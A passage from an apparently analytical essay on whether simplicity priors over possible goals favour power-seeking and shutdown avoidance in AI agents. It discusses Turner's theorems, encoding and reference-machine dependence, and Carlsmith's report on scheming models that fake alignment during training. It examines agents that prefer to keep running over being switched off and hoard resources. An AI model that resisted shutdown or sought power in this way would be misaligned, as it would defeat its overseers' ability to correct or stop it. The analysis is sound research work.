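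In the small environment, the odds depend heavily on how states are described. If the log stops at shutdown, the agent has one possible end state after pressing A and still has 512 after pressing B, so counting goals equally gives odds of 512 to 1 in favour of carrying on. For the same ten presses, the odds are 2 to 1 with no log and even with a log that continues after shutdown.

Ofer responded by changing what shutdown means. Instead of a dead agent, he imagined one whose robot is shut in a box and can't affect anything outside. If the box is a tiny fraction of the world, the agent is as good as dead for most purposes, yet what the robot does in the box still leaves traces. Many real shutdowns may be more like the box than like destruction, since someone can cut a system off from the outside while its processor keeps running. But an agent whose computer has no power does leave a bare branch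 in the tree, and Ofer agreed from the start that his argument fails if there is a time at which the agent can't influence its environment.

He also thought the real world might already contain a log. His argument requires only that someone could in principle work out every past action from the current state. If physics is deterministic and reversible, a complete description of the present fixes the past, so this condition holds except where two actions have exactly the same effect. Turner separately reached a similar conclusion, that if the dynamics are reversible and the state is fully visible, goals can in effect depend on past actions. But he added that without full visibility, reversibility isn't enough to remove the tendency. Turner and Tadepalli point out that the real world isn't fully observable, and an encoding built from an agent's sensors would normally lose most traces of past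 actions.

### Does a simplicity prior ignore the log?

The length of a goal that ignores the log is its old length plus the length of the rule that removes the log. If the log is a separate field, that rule is trivial. Suppose a Python reward program receives the state's number `s` and the log `h`, a list in which 0 stands for A and 1 for B. If OFF is state 0, the goal of being off is still `s<1`, which is 24 bits long. The program needs no extra code to ignore the log, so all the old goals keep their lengths and the odds among them don't change.

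The new goals can be short as well. `h[0]` takes 32 bits and returns 1 if the first press was B, so it rewards having carried on. `-h[0]` takes 40 bits and rewards having shut down. Turner argued against Ofer that, for any series of actions, it is easy to write a function that returns 1 if the log begins with that series and 0 otherwise. Ofer replied that very few rewards that depend on the log are simple. That is true, but a simplicity prior gives most of its weight to the short ones, so being rare doesn't mean they get little weight.

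We can calculate how much they matter. Leave aside the goals that make the agent indifferent, and let f be the share of the remaining weight that falls on goals about the log. Suppose those goals split evenly between the two buttons, which is a reasonable guess if neither button has a privileged number. Shutdown then holds at least f/2 of the weight, however strongly the other goals favour carrying on, so

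```
Odds ≤ (2 - f) / f
```

| Share of weight on goals about the log | Highest possible odds for carrying on |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3 to 1 |
| 1/10 | 19 to 1 |
| 1/100 | 199 to 1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,999 to 1 |

Ofer's better argument, which concerns f, is that the log is no more special than any other object that makes up a tiny part of the environment. If a state has a thousand fields and a program needs about ten bits to name any one of them, goals about the log should get about a thousandth of the weight, and odds of up to 1,999 to 1 remain possible. Turner answered that structure matters more than size, since the logged state splits neatly into a history and a world. Under a simplicity prior, that split makes the log easy to name. So a log in a field of its own can keep the odds in single figures if there are few other fields, but it hardly limits them if there are many.

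When the traces of past actions are scattered through the positions of atoms, both kinds of goal get longer. A goal about the first button press needs a program that recovers the press, perhaps by running the laws of motion backwards. That program may be long, in which case goals about past actions get very little weight. The rule that reduces the atoms to OFF, CHERRY or APPLE is long too, because it has to recognise a piece of fruit from a list of coordinates. If that rule takes 10,000 bits, every goal from the small environment may be up to 10,000 bits longer. These goals could keep the same weights relative to one another and still lose almost all their weight to goals defined directly on the coordinates, such as the average height of the atoms. Whether simplicity favours carrying on would then depend on goals that the small environment couldn't express.

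### Goals about whole histories

Turner compared three levels of detail in an environment of his own. An agent sees a small black-and-white image through a webcam for 50 steps and chooses one pixel to flip at each step. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", meaning that none of its later choices affects what it sees. With a two-by-two image, we can compare flipping the first pixel with flipping the second.

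The results depend on what a goal may take into account. The agent might care only about the final image, about the whole sequence of images, or about the images together with its own actions.

| A goal may depend on | Possibilities after dying | Possibilities after flipping the second pixel | Odds of survival, goals counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final image, with a mark for alive or dead | 1 | 8 | 8 to 1 |
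| The whole sequence of images | 1 | 4^49, about 3 × 10^29 | about 3 × 10^29 to 1 |
| The sequence of images and actions | 4^49 | 4^49 | even |

Turner gives a ratio of 16 to 1 for the final image, because a two-by-two image can look 16 different ways. But the agent must flip exactly one pixel at every step, so it can reach only 8 of those images at step 50. For a 100-by-100 image, he counts 10^196 possible sequences of images if the agent survives. He describes the tendency to survive as moderate for goals about states, strong for goals about sequences of observations, and absent for goals that also cover actions. An agent with an arbitrary goal of this last kind would look as if it were twitching at random.

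The tendency grows as the description includes more of the past and vanishes when it includes the agent's own actions. A designer can include those actions almost by accident. Turner notes that if each observation includes the agent's previous action, a goal about observations can do everything that a goal about actions can. In the two-by-two example, this adds two bits to each observation and reduces the ratio from 10^29:1 to 1:1.

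Turner thought that a simplicity prior wouldn't restore the tendency to seek power for goals about actions. A function that returns 1 if the agent takes a given action at a given step after a given history, and 0 otherwise, has a reasonably short program, and a similar program exists for every action and step. Rohin Shah had already shown how to turn any policy into a goal of this kind, by giving 1 to each action the policy chooses and 0 to every other. The goal's description is then only a fixed amount longer than the policy's. Policies such as "always take the first action" and "always choose the action whose name begins with A" are very short, and neither depends on whether the action keeps the agent alive.

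A reader raised the opposite difficulty. Many goals that could depend on actions ignore them, and those goals keep the strong tendency. They are a vanishing share when all goals count equally. Under a simplicity prior they may hold a large share, as goals that ignore the log may, because they need only the extra code that skips the actions. So neither the second nor the third row of Turner's table translates directly into simplicity-weighted odds.

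He told Ofer that he expected instrumental convergence to exist in practice because the goals we might give an agent are highly structured, and he mentioned a simplicity prior as a first approximation to that structure. But later in the exchange, he said it wasn't obvious that a simplicity prior would have the effect Ofer wanted, because so many simple goals refer to the history of actions.

For goals about states, Turner made a more persuasive informal argument. He asked how easy it is to write down such a goal that gives the agent no reason to survive or gain resources, and could think only of one that values death above everything else. He also invited Ofer to write a reward over the states of Pac-Man, with a discount rate near 1, for which the best play begins by circling the level anticlockwise. Such rewards provably exist, but they seem much harder to specify. This difficulty is a claim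 about short programs in the encoding people would naturally use for Pac-Man, and the same reward would be easy to write if the screen also showed a record of moves.

### Goals that depend on a few features

Descriptions can also leave information out. Turner came to think that realistic descriptions must, because designers reward things they can observe, such as dots eaten in Pac-Man or touchdowns in football. He therefore studied goals that depend on the world only through a feature map, which reduces each state to a few quantities. The reward is a weighted sum of those quantities, and goals differ only in their weights.

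His first example is a grid of six cells. From the start, the agent goes either left or right. On the left it can stop in a blank cell or on a triangle. On the right it can stop in a blank cell, on a circle or on a star. If a goal can give every cell its own reward, the theorem guarantees only that at least half of each orbit makes going right optimal, because the two stopping places on the left fit into the three on the right only once. (When the five rewards are all different, the true share is three fifths, since the highest is equally likely to fall on any cell.)

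Suppose the reward depends only on the shape under the agent, with one weight each for the triangle, the circle and the star, and 0 for a blank cell. The triangle gets the highest weight in one third of the shuffles, so going right is optimal in at least two thirds of them. This count includes ties. If all three weights are negative, a blank cell is best, and blank cells on either side are equally good.

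Leaving out detail strengthened the tendency here, but it can also weaken it. Turner mentions a feature map that records only whether the agent is alive or dead. Shuffling its two weights gives even odds between survival and death, whereas rewards over the full set of states might favour survival by 1,000 to 1 or more.

With coordinates as features, the outcome depends on where the cells lie. In one of Turner's grids, the agent starts at (0, 0) and can go up to (0, 1) or right to (1, 0), from which it can reach more cells. If some pair of weights on x and y makes going up strictly best, swapping the weights makes going right strictly better than going up. So at least half of all weightings favour going right.

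In his last grid, going left leads to (-1, 0) and then (-1, -1), and going right leads to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). The two sides are mirror images, but the theorem gives no result because exchanging x and y turns (-1, 0) into (0, -1), which isn't on the right-hand side. If both weights are -1, the agent goes left, where it can earn 2 at every step. Exchanging two equal weights changes nothing, so the entire orbit favours left.

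Turner identifies a condition that separates the cases. Take a symmetry of the environment that swaps some states with others. The theorems carry over to features if swapping the states and then computing the features gives the same result as computing the features and then swapping their names. With shapes, we can swap the triangle cell for the circle cell and read off "circle", or read off "triangle" and rename it "circle", and the results match. In the last grid, swapping (-1, 0) for (1, 0) gives an x value of 1, but no swap of names turns an x value of -1 into 1. The condition is sufficient for a feature-level tendency. Turner also states a more general requirement that if a plausible goal favours the smaller set of options, its shuffled versions must be plausible goals too.

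This requirement resembles the one that the simplicity prior failed when we shuffled rewards among states, since a shuffled goal could take hundreds of extra bits to describe. Shuffling adds much less length when goals are described by features. In the grid of shapes, a goal is a program such as `2*T+5*C+3*S`, and swapping the weights gives `5*T+2*C+3*S`, which has the same length. If the language gives the three shapes equally long names, a simplicity prior over such programs doesn't change when the weights are shuffled, and it favours going right by at least 2 to 1 among goals that aren't indifferent. This also avoids Ofer's objection about the length of the permutation.

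The result depends on the list of features, however, and a program that reads the same grid could use a different list. If the map merges the circle and the star into "round or pointed thing", each side has one feature. A language with a one-letter word for triangles and ten-letter words for circles and stars would also break the symmetry. In the last grid, every cell on the left is the negative of a cell on the right, so changing the sign of both weights swaps the two sides exactly. A prior that gives a goal and its negative the same probability would therefore make the odds even, and one that penalises minus signs would favour going right.

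### When the features are amounts of resources

Turner then applied feature maps to two video games, making predictions by reasoning rather than running experiments. In the first, an agent learns to play the strategy game StarCraft II against a fixed opponent, and its reward at the end of the game is a weighted sum of the amounts of each resource it holds. If all the weights are 0, training has nothing to reinforce, and the agent soon loses. If all are negative, it learns to throw away what it has and gather nothing more, after which losing doesn't affect its reward. If any weight is positive, it learns to gather as much of that resource as it can, which requires it to survive.

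The other game is Minecraft, where the reward depends on the iron ore and coal stored in chests near the starting point after two in-game days. As in the first game, an agent with negative weights on both doesn't hoard, and one with a positive weight on either tends to stay alive if it learns well enough. Turner remarked that nobody needed the theorem to see any of this. The examples also show that one positive weight is enough to lead to gathering, so shuffling the weights can't turn a goal that leads to gathering into one that doesn't.

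If the description of states already includes the amount of each resource, goals that call for gathering resources are among the shortest. Naming one of 32 quantities takes 5 bits, and the goal of having as much of it as possible needs no more bits if the program returns the quantity itself. The goal of having as little as possible also needs a minus sign, which takes about one bit in an efficient code. A goal that rewards having a resource therefore has at most about twice the weight of its opposite.

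Including goals that combine several resources raises the odds somewhat. Suppose half the weight falls on goals that mention one resource, a quarter on goals that mention two, an eighth on goals that mention three, and so on. If plus and minus signs are equally short, goals with only minus signs get 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ..., or a third of the weight, so the odds in favour of gathering are 2 to 1. If a minus sign takes one bit more than a plus, the odds are 4 to 1. Counting every combination of signs for ten resources equally would give odds of 1,023 to 1, because only one of the 1,024 combinations is all minus. A simplicity prior gives much lower odds because it favours goals with few terms, where a single sign often determines whether gathering helps.

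Gathering resources isn't quite the same as avoiding shutdown, though, and the difference helps the claim that simple goals favour power-seeking. Once it has nothing left, an agent with only negative weights doesn't care whether it is shut down, and indifferent goals count for neither side of the odds. The agent may even need to stay in the game for a few moves to get rid of its starting stock. One reader went further, suggesting to Turner that in a competitive game, a player who wants to end with nothing might first have to cripple the opponent to stop it interfering, and with a large enough starting stock might build more facilities just to spend faster. Turner said that he had assumed a fixed opponent and the game's normal starting resources, which the player can use up by building a unit or two. He agreed that other games would create other incentives.

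Another commenter described a similar case in chess, a variant in which a player wins by forcing the opponent to checkmate them. The aim is reversed, but the first half of the game looks much like normal chess because a player needs a dominant position to force an opponent to do anything. An agent whose goal has its sign changed would be content with shutdown only if the reversed outcome came about without effort.

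### Are physically simple goals hungry for resources?

Resource goals may not be short in a more fundamental description, because nothing in basic physics corresponds to "iron ore in chests". Suppose that the state lists the position and speed of every atom. Some of the shortest goals then concern totals that no action can change, such as the number of atoms or the total energy of a closed system, so the agent is indifferent between its actions. For the other short goals, there is an argument that they favour power-seeking and an argument that they don't, and the same short program can be used in both.

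The argument that simple goals favour power-seeking starts from totals that are taken over the whole world and can change. Take the goal of minimising the total energy of motion, which a program can score by adding up mass times speed squared and putting a minus sign in front. Wind, rivers and traffic all lower the agent's score. An agent that stays on could dam the rivers and stop the traffic, so it does better than one that shuts down, provided that it can still more motion than it causes. The opposite goal, maximising the energy of motion, also gives it plenty to do. Neither sign produces a goal that favours shutdown, because the total is at neither its minimum nor its maximum when the agent is off.

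The case against hunger uses an encoding that lists only the robot's own parts. Minimising the energy of motion now means keeping the robot still. If a running robot always has a fan or a motor turning, being off is the best state available, and a patient agent shuts down at once. The program and its length are the same under both encodings. Only what the state describes has changed, and no translation constant connects the two descriptions, because the robot's parts don't determine how fast the rivers flow.

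## Is there a natural machine or a natural description of states?

If we had good reason to treat one reference machine and one state encoding as the right ones, we could ignore the different odds we get from others. Most people feel that some machines are more natural than others. For example, a machine that runs an ordinary programming language seems more natural than one whose designer assigned the one-bit program 0 to the goal of being off. It is hard to say why without assuming an answer to the question about power-seeking.

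### A random walk among machines

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller tried to derive how natural machines are from how easily they imitate one another. He begins with a string of a million random bits and two universal machines, one nice and one bad. The nice machine has no short program for the string, so a random program prints it there with a probability of about 2^-1,000,000. The bad machine is V from earlier, with k = 1 and the string in place of a goal. Any program that starts with 0 prints the string on this machine, so its probability is above 1/2.

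The bad machine can imitate the nice one with one extra bit, but the nice machine needs a program containing the whole string to imitate the bad one. Müller proposes that unnatural machines are hard to imitate, and he uses a random walk to quantify this.

After a universal machine reads one random bit, it treats the rest of its input exactly as some machine would from the start, so a series of random bits gives a random walk from machine to machine. The walk only moves to universal machines, and when both bits lead to one, it takes each with probability 1/2. The bad machine becomes the nice one after a 1, but after a 0 it can only print its string and is no longer universal, so the walk never makes that move. The walk therefore leaves the bad machine at the first step, and to return from the nice one it would need about a million particular bits.

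Müller hoped that the share of time the walk spends at each machine would approach a fixed value in the long run. Averaging over all machines, weighted by these values, would then give probabilities that do not depend on any single machine.

The shares don't settle down. Müller proves this by constructing a chain of universal machines M1, M2, M3 and so on, starting from an ordinary machine U:

```
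Mi reads i bits.
If all i bits are 0, it becomes U.
Otherwise it becomes M(i+1).
```

Each machine Mi in the chain is universal because i zeros turn it into U. The walk passes from M1 to M2 with probability 1/2, from M2 to M3 with probability 3/4, then 7/8, and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.289, so a walk that starts at M1 has at least roughly that chance of following the chain for ever and never coming back. Since the walk can also get from any universal machine to any other, the long-run share of every machine is zero. Müller compares M1 to a computer virus because each machine in the chain mostly produces a slightly altered copy of itself.

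He also found smaller sets of machines on which the walk does settle down. In one of them, every machine has a reset code, a short string that makes it restart as the same fixed machine. If the code is two bits long, the fixed machine gets a weight of at least 1/4. But someone has to choose the fixed machine and the code, so the result still depends on an arbitrary choice.

Even where the weights exist, they would do little to rule out the machines that matter here. Müller proves that if machine C can imitate machine D with n bits, D weighs at least 2^-n times as much as C. For the bad machine, n is about a million. For a machine with the goal of being off built in, n is the length of an interpreter plus about a line of code, so the guaranteed weight is far larger.

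### Renaming

Müller's second proof explains the failure better. It works with any one-to-one renaming of strings that a program can carry out, applied to the output of every machine. If machine C imitates machine D after reading certain bits, then C with its outputs renamed imitates D with its outputs renamed after reading the same bits. So renaming preserves the whole pattern of which machines imitate which, and how many bits each imitation takes.

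Weights based only on this pattern must give a machine and its renamed version the same weight, and a string and its new name the same probability. On the set of all universal machines, a renaming can turn any string into any other, so infinitely many strings would have equal probability. Since probabilities can't add up to more than 1, each would have to be 0. Choosing a smaller set doesn't help, because the renamed set is an equally good choice and gives the same probabilities to different strings.

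Müller uses a box of gas as an example. To measure the complexity of its exact state, we have to write the state as a string, and we can list the positions or the velocities first, in any of several number formats. Switching formats gives the same state a different name. He concludes that every attempt to remove the constants from description length must fail, because it will meet this ambiguity. I think this goes a little beyond his proof, which covers methods that use only how machines imitate one another. The argument extends to any other property that renaming leaves unchanged. A method that took account of what the strings stand for could avoid this problem, but it would have to explain why one name suits a thing better than another.

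For goals, the renaming applies to the labels that a reward program reads. In the example with eight numbered states, machine B gave shutdown 60.7 per cent of the weight of the ten short rewards when shutdown was number 0, and 3.6 per cent when it was number 3. Suppose machine B' swaps the labels 0 and 3 and then does what B would do. B' is related to the other renamed machines exactly as B is to the originals, so no method of Müller's kind can prefer B to B', even though B' gives shutdown only 3.6 per cent when shutdown is number 0.

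Fundamental physics doesn't settle the labels either. It may determine which quantities belong in the description of a state, but it doesn't determine their order. Suppose a state is a list `r` of a thousand physical quantities, one of which is the robot's power consumption. A Python program for the goal of maximising it is `r[0]` if it comes first, but might be `r[731]` if it comes further down. The second program is two characters longer, so at 8 bits per character, moving the quantity to the front multiplies that goal's weight by 2^16, or 65,536.

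When the number of states is finite, the weightings that renaming the states does not change are the permutation-invariant ones, which give equal weight to every goal in an orbit. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by Christian Tarsney, assumes this kind of weighting in the proof described earlier.

But a weighting that ignores the names of states is the equal counting that Thorstad rejected, since it has to treat helping an old lady and robbing her as interchangeable. The reply that a sophisticated agent would value Dreamland's many similar states alike relies on a description under which those states count as similar. So a measure over goals either ignores the names of the states and faces Thorstad's objection, or depends on the names, which then need a defence.

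### Short interpreters in both directions

A less ambitious proposal is to start from a reference machine that everyone accepts and allow other machines only if they are close to it. One such requirement, which Leike and Hutter trace to Hutter's 2005 book, is that a machine used for a prior should have a short interpreter on the reference machine. They consider adding the reverse requirement, that the reference machine should have a short interpreter on the new one. The purpose is to limit the bias anyone can introduce by building a machine with very short programs for complicated and unusual environments.

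If the two interpreters total at most 30 bits, the earlier bound implies that the odds for goals on the new machine are within a factor of about a billion of those on the reference machine.

The demands exclude only some bad machines. Leike and Hutter work out the interpreter lengths for their two constructions. The machine that makes AIXI indifferent between all actions for its first m steps needs m extra bits to run the ordinary machine, so a limit of a few hundred bits excludes it when m is a thousand. The machine that makes AIXI follow a fixed policy is hard to imitate only if the policy is complicated, so the demands may admit it if the policy is simple. Similarly, the demands exclude a machine with an elaborate goal built in, but they may admit one with the goal of being off, because that goal is about as short as a goal can be.

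Leike and Hutter object that the proposal just moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. We can't use a further machine to settle which reference machine is natural, since we would have to ask the same question about that machine. Interpreter lengths can't settle it either, because the sum of the two lengths is the same whichever machine of the pair we call the reference. By that measure, an ordinary machine is exactly as odd relative to V as V is relative to the ordinary machine. Looking for the largest cluster of machines that can all imitate one another using short interpreters doesn't help, because renaming turns any such cluster into another of the same size, with the same interpreter lengths.

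In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) proves that an agent using Thompson sampling approaches the best possible performance in the long run. Such an agent acts on hypotheses picked at random according to their current probability. The guarantee depends on a long run of observations, which aren't available for a forecast about agents that nobody has built.

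### Green places and grue places

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the general problem in 1955 as the "new riddle of induction". In a version suited to rewards, a place is grue if it is green and the date is before some day T, or blue and the date is T or later. A place is bleen if it is blue and the date is before T, or green and the date is T or later.

Suppose a robot is trained only in green rooms, and only before time T. After T it faces a new choice. It can enter OFF, a green room where it permanently loses power, or follow a corridor to two blue rooms where it can keep working. Its goal might be to be in green places, or to be in grue places, which are green before T or blue after it. Both goals gave identical rewards throughout training, but after T the green goal leads the robot to shut down and the grue goal leads it to keep working.

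Two small languages, G and H, each use three-bit words. Both have a word `before`, which takes two descriptions and applies the left one until T and the right one from then on. G also has the words `green` and `blue`, and H has `grue` and `bleen`.

| Goal | Program in G | Program in H | Favours after T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be in green places | `green` (3 bits) | `before grue bleen` (9 bits) | shutting down |
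| Be in grue places | `before green blue` (9 bits) | `grue` (3 bits) | carrying on |

Between these two goals, G gives odds of 64 to 1 in favour of shutting down and H gives 64 to 1 in favour of carrying on. G and H have the same grammar and number of words, and they can express the same things.

One reason to prefer G to H is that a camera responds to the wavelength of light and not to the date, so an encoding built from camera images will have a shorter test for green than for grue. This is a better reason than the fact that H's words are defined using a date, because someone who grew up with H would need a date to define G's words. In H, the green places are those that are grue before T and bleen afterwards.

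That seems to me a good reason to use G for a robot with a camera, but it relies on a fact about the robot, not on a standard of simplicity that applies to all languages. To support the claim about power-seeking, someone would have to find the corresponding fact about being off. They could look inside trained networks, which may have their own set of easily available concepts.

### Choosing a language is choosing a prior

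Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, draws a Bayesian lesson from Goodman. Past data always fit many patterns, so nobody can extrapolate without assuming which patterns are likely to continue. Bayesians express that assumption in the prior.

He uses this to test an argument for Occam's razor that he finds suggested in many writings on Solomonoff's predictor. The predictor favours continuations that make the data more compressible, and it converges on the truth in essentially every case. The argument is that a preference for simplicity therefore leads to the truth.

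Sterkenburg relies on the theorem by Wood and colleagues, described earlier, that every predictor built from a universal machine is a suitably weighted Bayesian average over all hypotheses that a program can approximate from below. Described this way, the predictor has no obvious preference for simplicity. It succeeds because it gives some weight to every hypothesis in a very large class, and a Bayesian predictor converges on the truth whenever the truth is in its class. The argument therefore shows only that the predictor works if the truth is in that class, which gives Occam's razor no independent support.

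The corresponding assumption about goals is that the agent's goal is computable. This is the only assumption that all simplicity priors share, whichever reference machine they use. It can't favour staying on, because the goal of being in the off state and the goal of being in any other state are both computable.

Solomonoff long regarded the dependence on a machine as "a serious flaw" and looked for an objective device that would remove it, but in later writings he accepted the choice of machine as an unavoidable piece of prior information. Sterkenburg compares this change with that of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a purely logical measure of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Carnap proposed one measure in the 1940s, without claiming that it was the only adequate one, and by 1952 he had moved to a family of measures indexed by a number between zero and infinity.

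Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that the order of the choices matters. If we fix two machines and then examine longer and longer strings, the complexity per bit on the two machines converges, but if we fix a string and then choose the machines, its complexity on them can differ by any amount. The argument about power-seeking falls under the second, worse case, because we know the goal of being off before anyone has chosen a language.

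He also points out that any computable method of prediction counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal for some choice of universal machine and limits on computing time. Likewise, advice to use a simplicity prior is compatible with any computable weighting of a finite list of goals unless the advice specifies a machine.

In a footnote, Sterkenburg summarises a dilemma that Neth posed in 2023 for defenders of Solomonoff's method. They answer the complaint that the prior depends on the machine by saying that different priors converge as data accumulate. They answer the complaint that nobody can compute the prior by saying that a computer can approximate it. Neth argues that they can't use both replies, because two computable approximations need not converge.

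For example, two forecasters, Ann and Bob, might each approximate a simplicity prior over goals by ignoring all programs longer than 20 bits. The shortest program for the goal of being off is 20 bits long on Ann's machine and 21 on Bob's. Ann gives this goal a small weight, which grows if the agent keeps shutting down. Bob gives it zero weight, which no amount of evidence can raise.

Neither reply does much to defend the claim about power-seeking, which is therefore in a weaker position than Solomonoff's predictor. Without observations of the agent, nothing makes even the exact priors converge. Any calculated odds will also come from an approximation on a particular machine.

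One reply is to agree with the later Solomonoff that the choice of language is a prior belief, and to defend that belief. If engineers write an agent's goal in Python, and the program reads a particular log file, then Python is the right language and the file's format the right description of states for forecasting that agent's goal. I find this reply reasonable, but the conclusion then rests on evidence about how engineers write goals. Sterkenburg remarks that arguments for a natural machine "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases". Simplicity adds only the rule that each extra bit halves the weight, and that rule needs evidence too.

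### Agreement among ordinary languages

Another answer is to stop looking for a single best machine and require only that the claim hold for every language people actually use. Nobody programs in H or on V. If Python, Lisp and binary lambda calculus all gave large odds in the same direction, different odds on some contrived machine would seem a poor reason to reject the claim.

This standard is clear enough to test, and a strong enough result could meet it. The shortest tests for OFF that we compared in Python and JavaScript differed in length by eight bits. Suppose the odds in Python were a million to one in favour of carrying on, and no ordinary language changed the total weight of either side by a factor of more than 2^8. The odds would then be at least 15 to 1 in every ordinary language.

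Kraft's inequality also limits the odds that such a class can support. It caps the odds in each language, as before, so the language with the shortest program for a goal that favours shutdown sets the limit for the whole class. If OFF is state 0, `!s` is a JavaScript program for such a goal, and it takes 16 bits, or 24 with a character to mark the end of the program. The languages in a class that includes JavaScript therefore can't all give odds above about 17 million to one.

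Ordinary programming languages also provide poor independent evidence, because they share so many conventions. Python, JavaScript and C all treat the number 0 as false, while Ruby treats it as true. So `!s` picks out state 0 in JavaScript but no number in Ruby. If Python, JavaScript and C gave the same result about shutdown, part of the reason might be a habit their designers shared. That habit is evidence about an agent's goal if programmers wrote the goal, and much weaker evidence if the goal came from somewhere else.

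One could state a condition that a language must meet instead of listing acceptable languages. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* needs such a condition to exclude the degenerate language that encodes one chosen account of a person's behaviour as 0. The argument requires only that a few operations, such as reversing a reward function together with the planner that acts on it, add only a few bits to a description, so it doesn't need a complete definition of a reasonable language. Anyone can check this for a given language by writing the code. The degenerate language fails because reversing the chosen account produces one with an extremely long description.

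A similar condition for power-seeking would limit how many bits it takes to change the sign of a reward and to specify some goal that favours shutdown. Suppose the first takes at most c bits and the second at most k. The odds in favour of carrying on are then at least 2^-c, by the argument from negation, and below 2^k, by Kraft's inequality. For Python, with OFF as state 0, c is 24 and k is 32, counting the character that marks the end. The odds therefore lie between about one in 17 million and about four billion to one.

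That range is enough for a conclusion like Armstrong and Mindermann's, that simplicity can't be used to choose between two opposite accounts. Their conclusion needs the two descriptions to be only about equally long, so a few bits either way don't matter. The claim that simple goals favour power-seeking needs one side to outweigh the other, so a few bits can decide it. G and H differ only in vocabulary, so both would pass a test based on operations that take little computation.

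A stronger condition would also cover the vocabulary, by requiring a language to give every goal the same length as all the goals obtained from it by shuffling the terminal states. This would restore the high odds that equal counting gives. But the condition is permutation invariance as a rule about languages, so Thorstad's objection applies to it too. Python fails the condition if an engineer encodes "off" as 0, because the test for that state, `s<1`, is shorter than the test for another state, such as `s==731`.

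## Do an agent's own learned features settle the encoding?

The best reason for preferring the language of green to the language of grue was a fact about the robot's camera, and the same idea extends to the whole agent. A modern agent is usually a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (parameters, or weights) that training tunes until the network's outputs score well. During training, the network learns to compute its own features, such as how strongly an image suggests a wheel. We could call a goal simple if this particular network can represent it with few resources. The network's design would then replace the reference machine, and its features would replace the state encoding. These features come from training, whereas Turner picked his by hand.

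### Rewriting the network or counting its parameters

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this idea in *Scheming AIs*, his report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. One argument he examines is that training favours such systems because many different goals could motivate the pretence, so training can select a very simple one.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who has made this argument, measures the simplicity of a network's algorithm by how long the code would be if someone rewrote it in a language such as Python. Carlsmith calls this re-writing simplicity. Someone has to choose the language, so the problem of the reference machine returns. The usual reply is that changing the machine adds only a constant, but Carlsmith is unsure when such constants matter. He suspects that some discussions tacitly rely on "simplicity realism",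 the view that simplicity is an objective property that every measure tracks imperfectly. He grants that different measures often agree, but he doesn't want to assume this view.

Carlsmith prefers to measure simplicity by how many parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm, which he calls parameter simplicity. This measure doesn't depend on a programming language. The network also has a limited number of parameters, so an algorithm that uses fewer of them leaves more for everything else that earns reward. He finds this the most convincing reason for training to favour simplicity. He leaves open how to count these parameters, which is a serious gap because a network doesn't store its goal in a separate, identifiable set of parameters, and the same parameters can serve several purposes.

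Carlsmith also warns against calling something simple merely because it is probable. If "simple for this network" meant "what this network tends to learn", it would be true by definition that networks tend to learn simple goals. We need a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on how often the network learns the goal.

### How odd can a physical system's language be?

Some defenders of simplicity arguments think that physics limits how strange an agent's language can be. Suppose a goal takes N bits to describe in an ordinary language and only n bits in the agent's own. By the invariance theorem, the agent's machinery must then take at least about N - n bits to describe. We can redescribe any behaviour as the pursuit of some goal about the whole history of the universe, but many of these goals would take more bits to write down than any physical system could store, so no real agent could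 have a language that describes them briefly.

This reasoning is sound, but it rules out only absurd cases. A network with a trillion 16-bit parameters stores 16 trillion bits, enough to hold short names for an enormous number of goals. The goal of being off is already short to state in ordinary language, so an agent would need to store very little extra to have an even shorter word for it.

### What it costs to point at a concept

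Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save. He assumes that a model has about a trillion parameters, that at most 1 per cent of them represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that the model has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, so a goal that took only one would save at most 999,999, about a millionth of the model's capacity.

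Even this overstates the saving, because a capable agent needs the concept of honesty to understand people, whatever its goal. The relevant quantity is the extra information needed to make a concept the agent already has guide its actions. Hubinger describes this as a pointer, as if the agent had a slot for its goal that referred to the concept. Suppose the agent's model of the world has 2^50 concepts. A 50-bit address can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion parameters. Carlsmith concludes that goals may differ very little in simplicity.

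Carlsmith, however, compares the extra complexity with the network's total capacity, whereas under a simplicity prior 50 bits change a goal's weight by a factor of about 10^15. The right comparison depends on how strongly training penalises each extra parameter. If the only pressure against using extra parameters is that they could be useful elsewhere, 50 out of a trillion hardly matter, and training would give goals almost equal weight.

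The pointer picture could support the claim that simple goals favour power-seeking. If the pointers to all of an agent's concepts are equally long, the concepts get equal weight. For an agent with one concept of being off and a thousand concepts of things it could pursue only while running, the odds would then be a thousand to one in favour of continuing to run.

But addresses may differ in length. Carlsmith imagines a database in which "pleasure" is entry 15 and "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of imperfect beauty, is entry 125,355. In binary, these addresses take 4 and 17 bits, and the 13-bit difference gives "pleasure" about 8,000 times the weight. He adds that concepts that matter during training might become simpler to specify as goals. If so, training an agent to accept shutdown would shorten the address of "being off", and so shorten both the goal of being off and the goal of avoiding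 it.

Carlsmith points out that if training selects very strongly for simplicity and the route it takes doesn't matter, an agent trained only to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen because that happened to be the simplest long-term goal. He doubts this, and experiments so far support his doubt. When the mice in the cheese mazes went wrong, they headed for the dish, which had been beside the cheese for most of their training.

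### Does each extra bit halve the weight in real networks?

Some evidence for the halving rule comes from studies of what networks compute when their parameters are random. Many parameter settings make a network compute the same function. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) proposed that simple functions correspond to far more settings than complex ones.

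Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested the idea on a very small system. Their networks read seven bits and output 0 or 1, so there are 128 possible inputs and 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They drew the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced. To measure a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 outputs as a string and applied a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is related to the compression used in zip files and gives a low score to strings with many repeated patterns.

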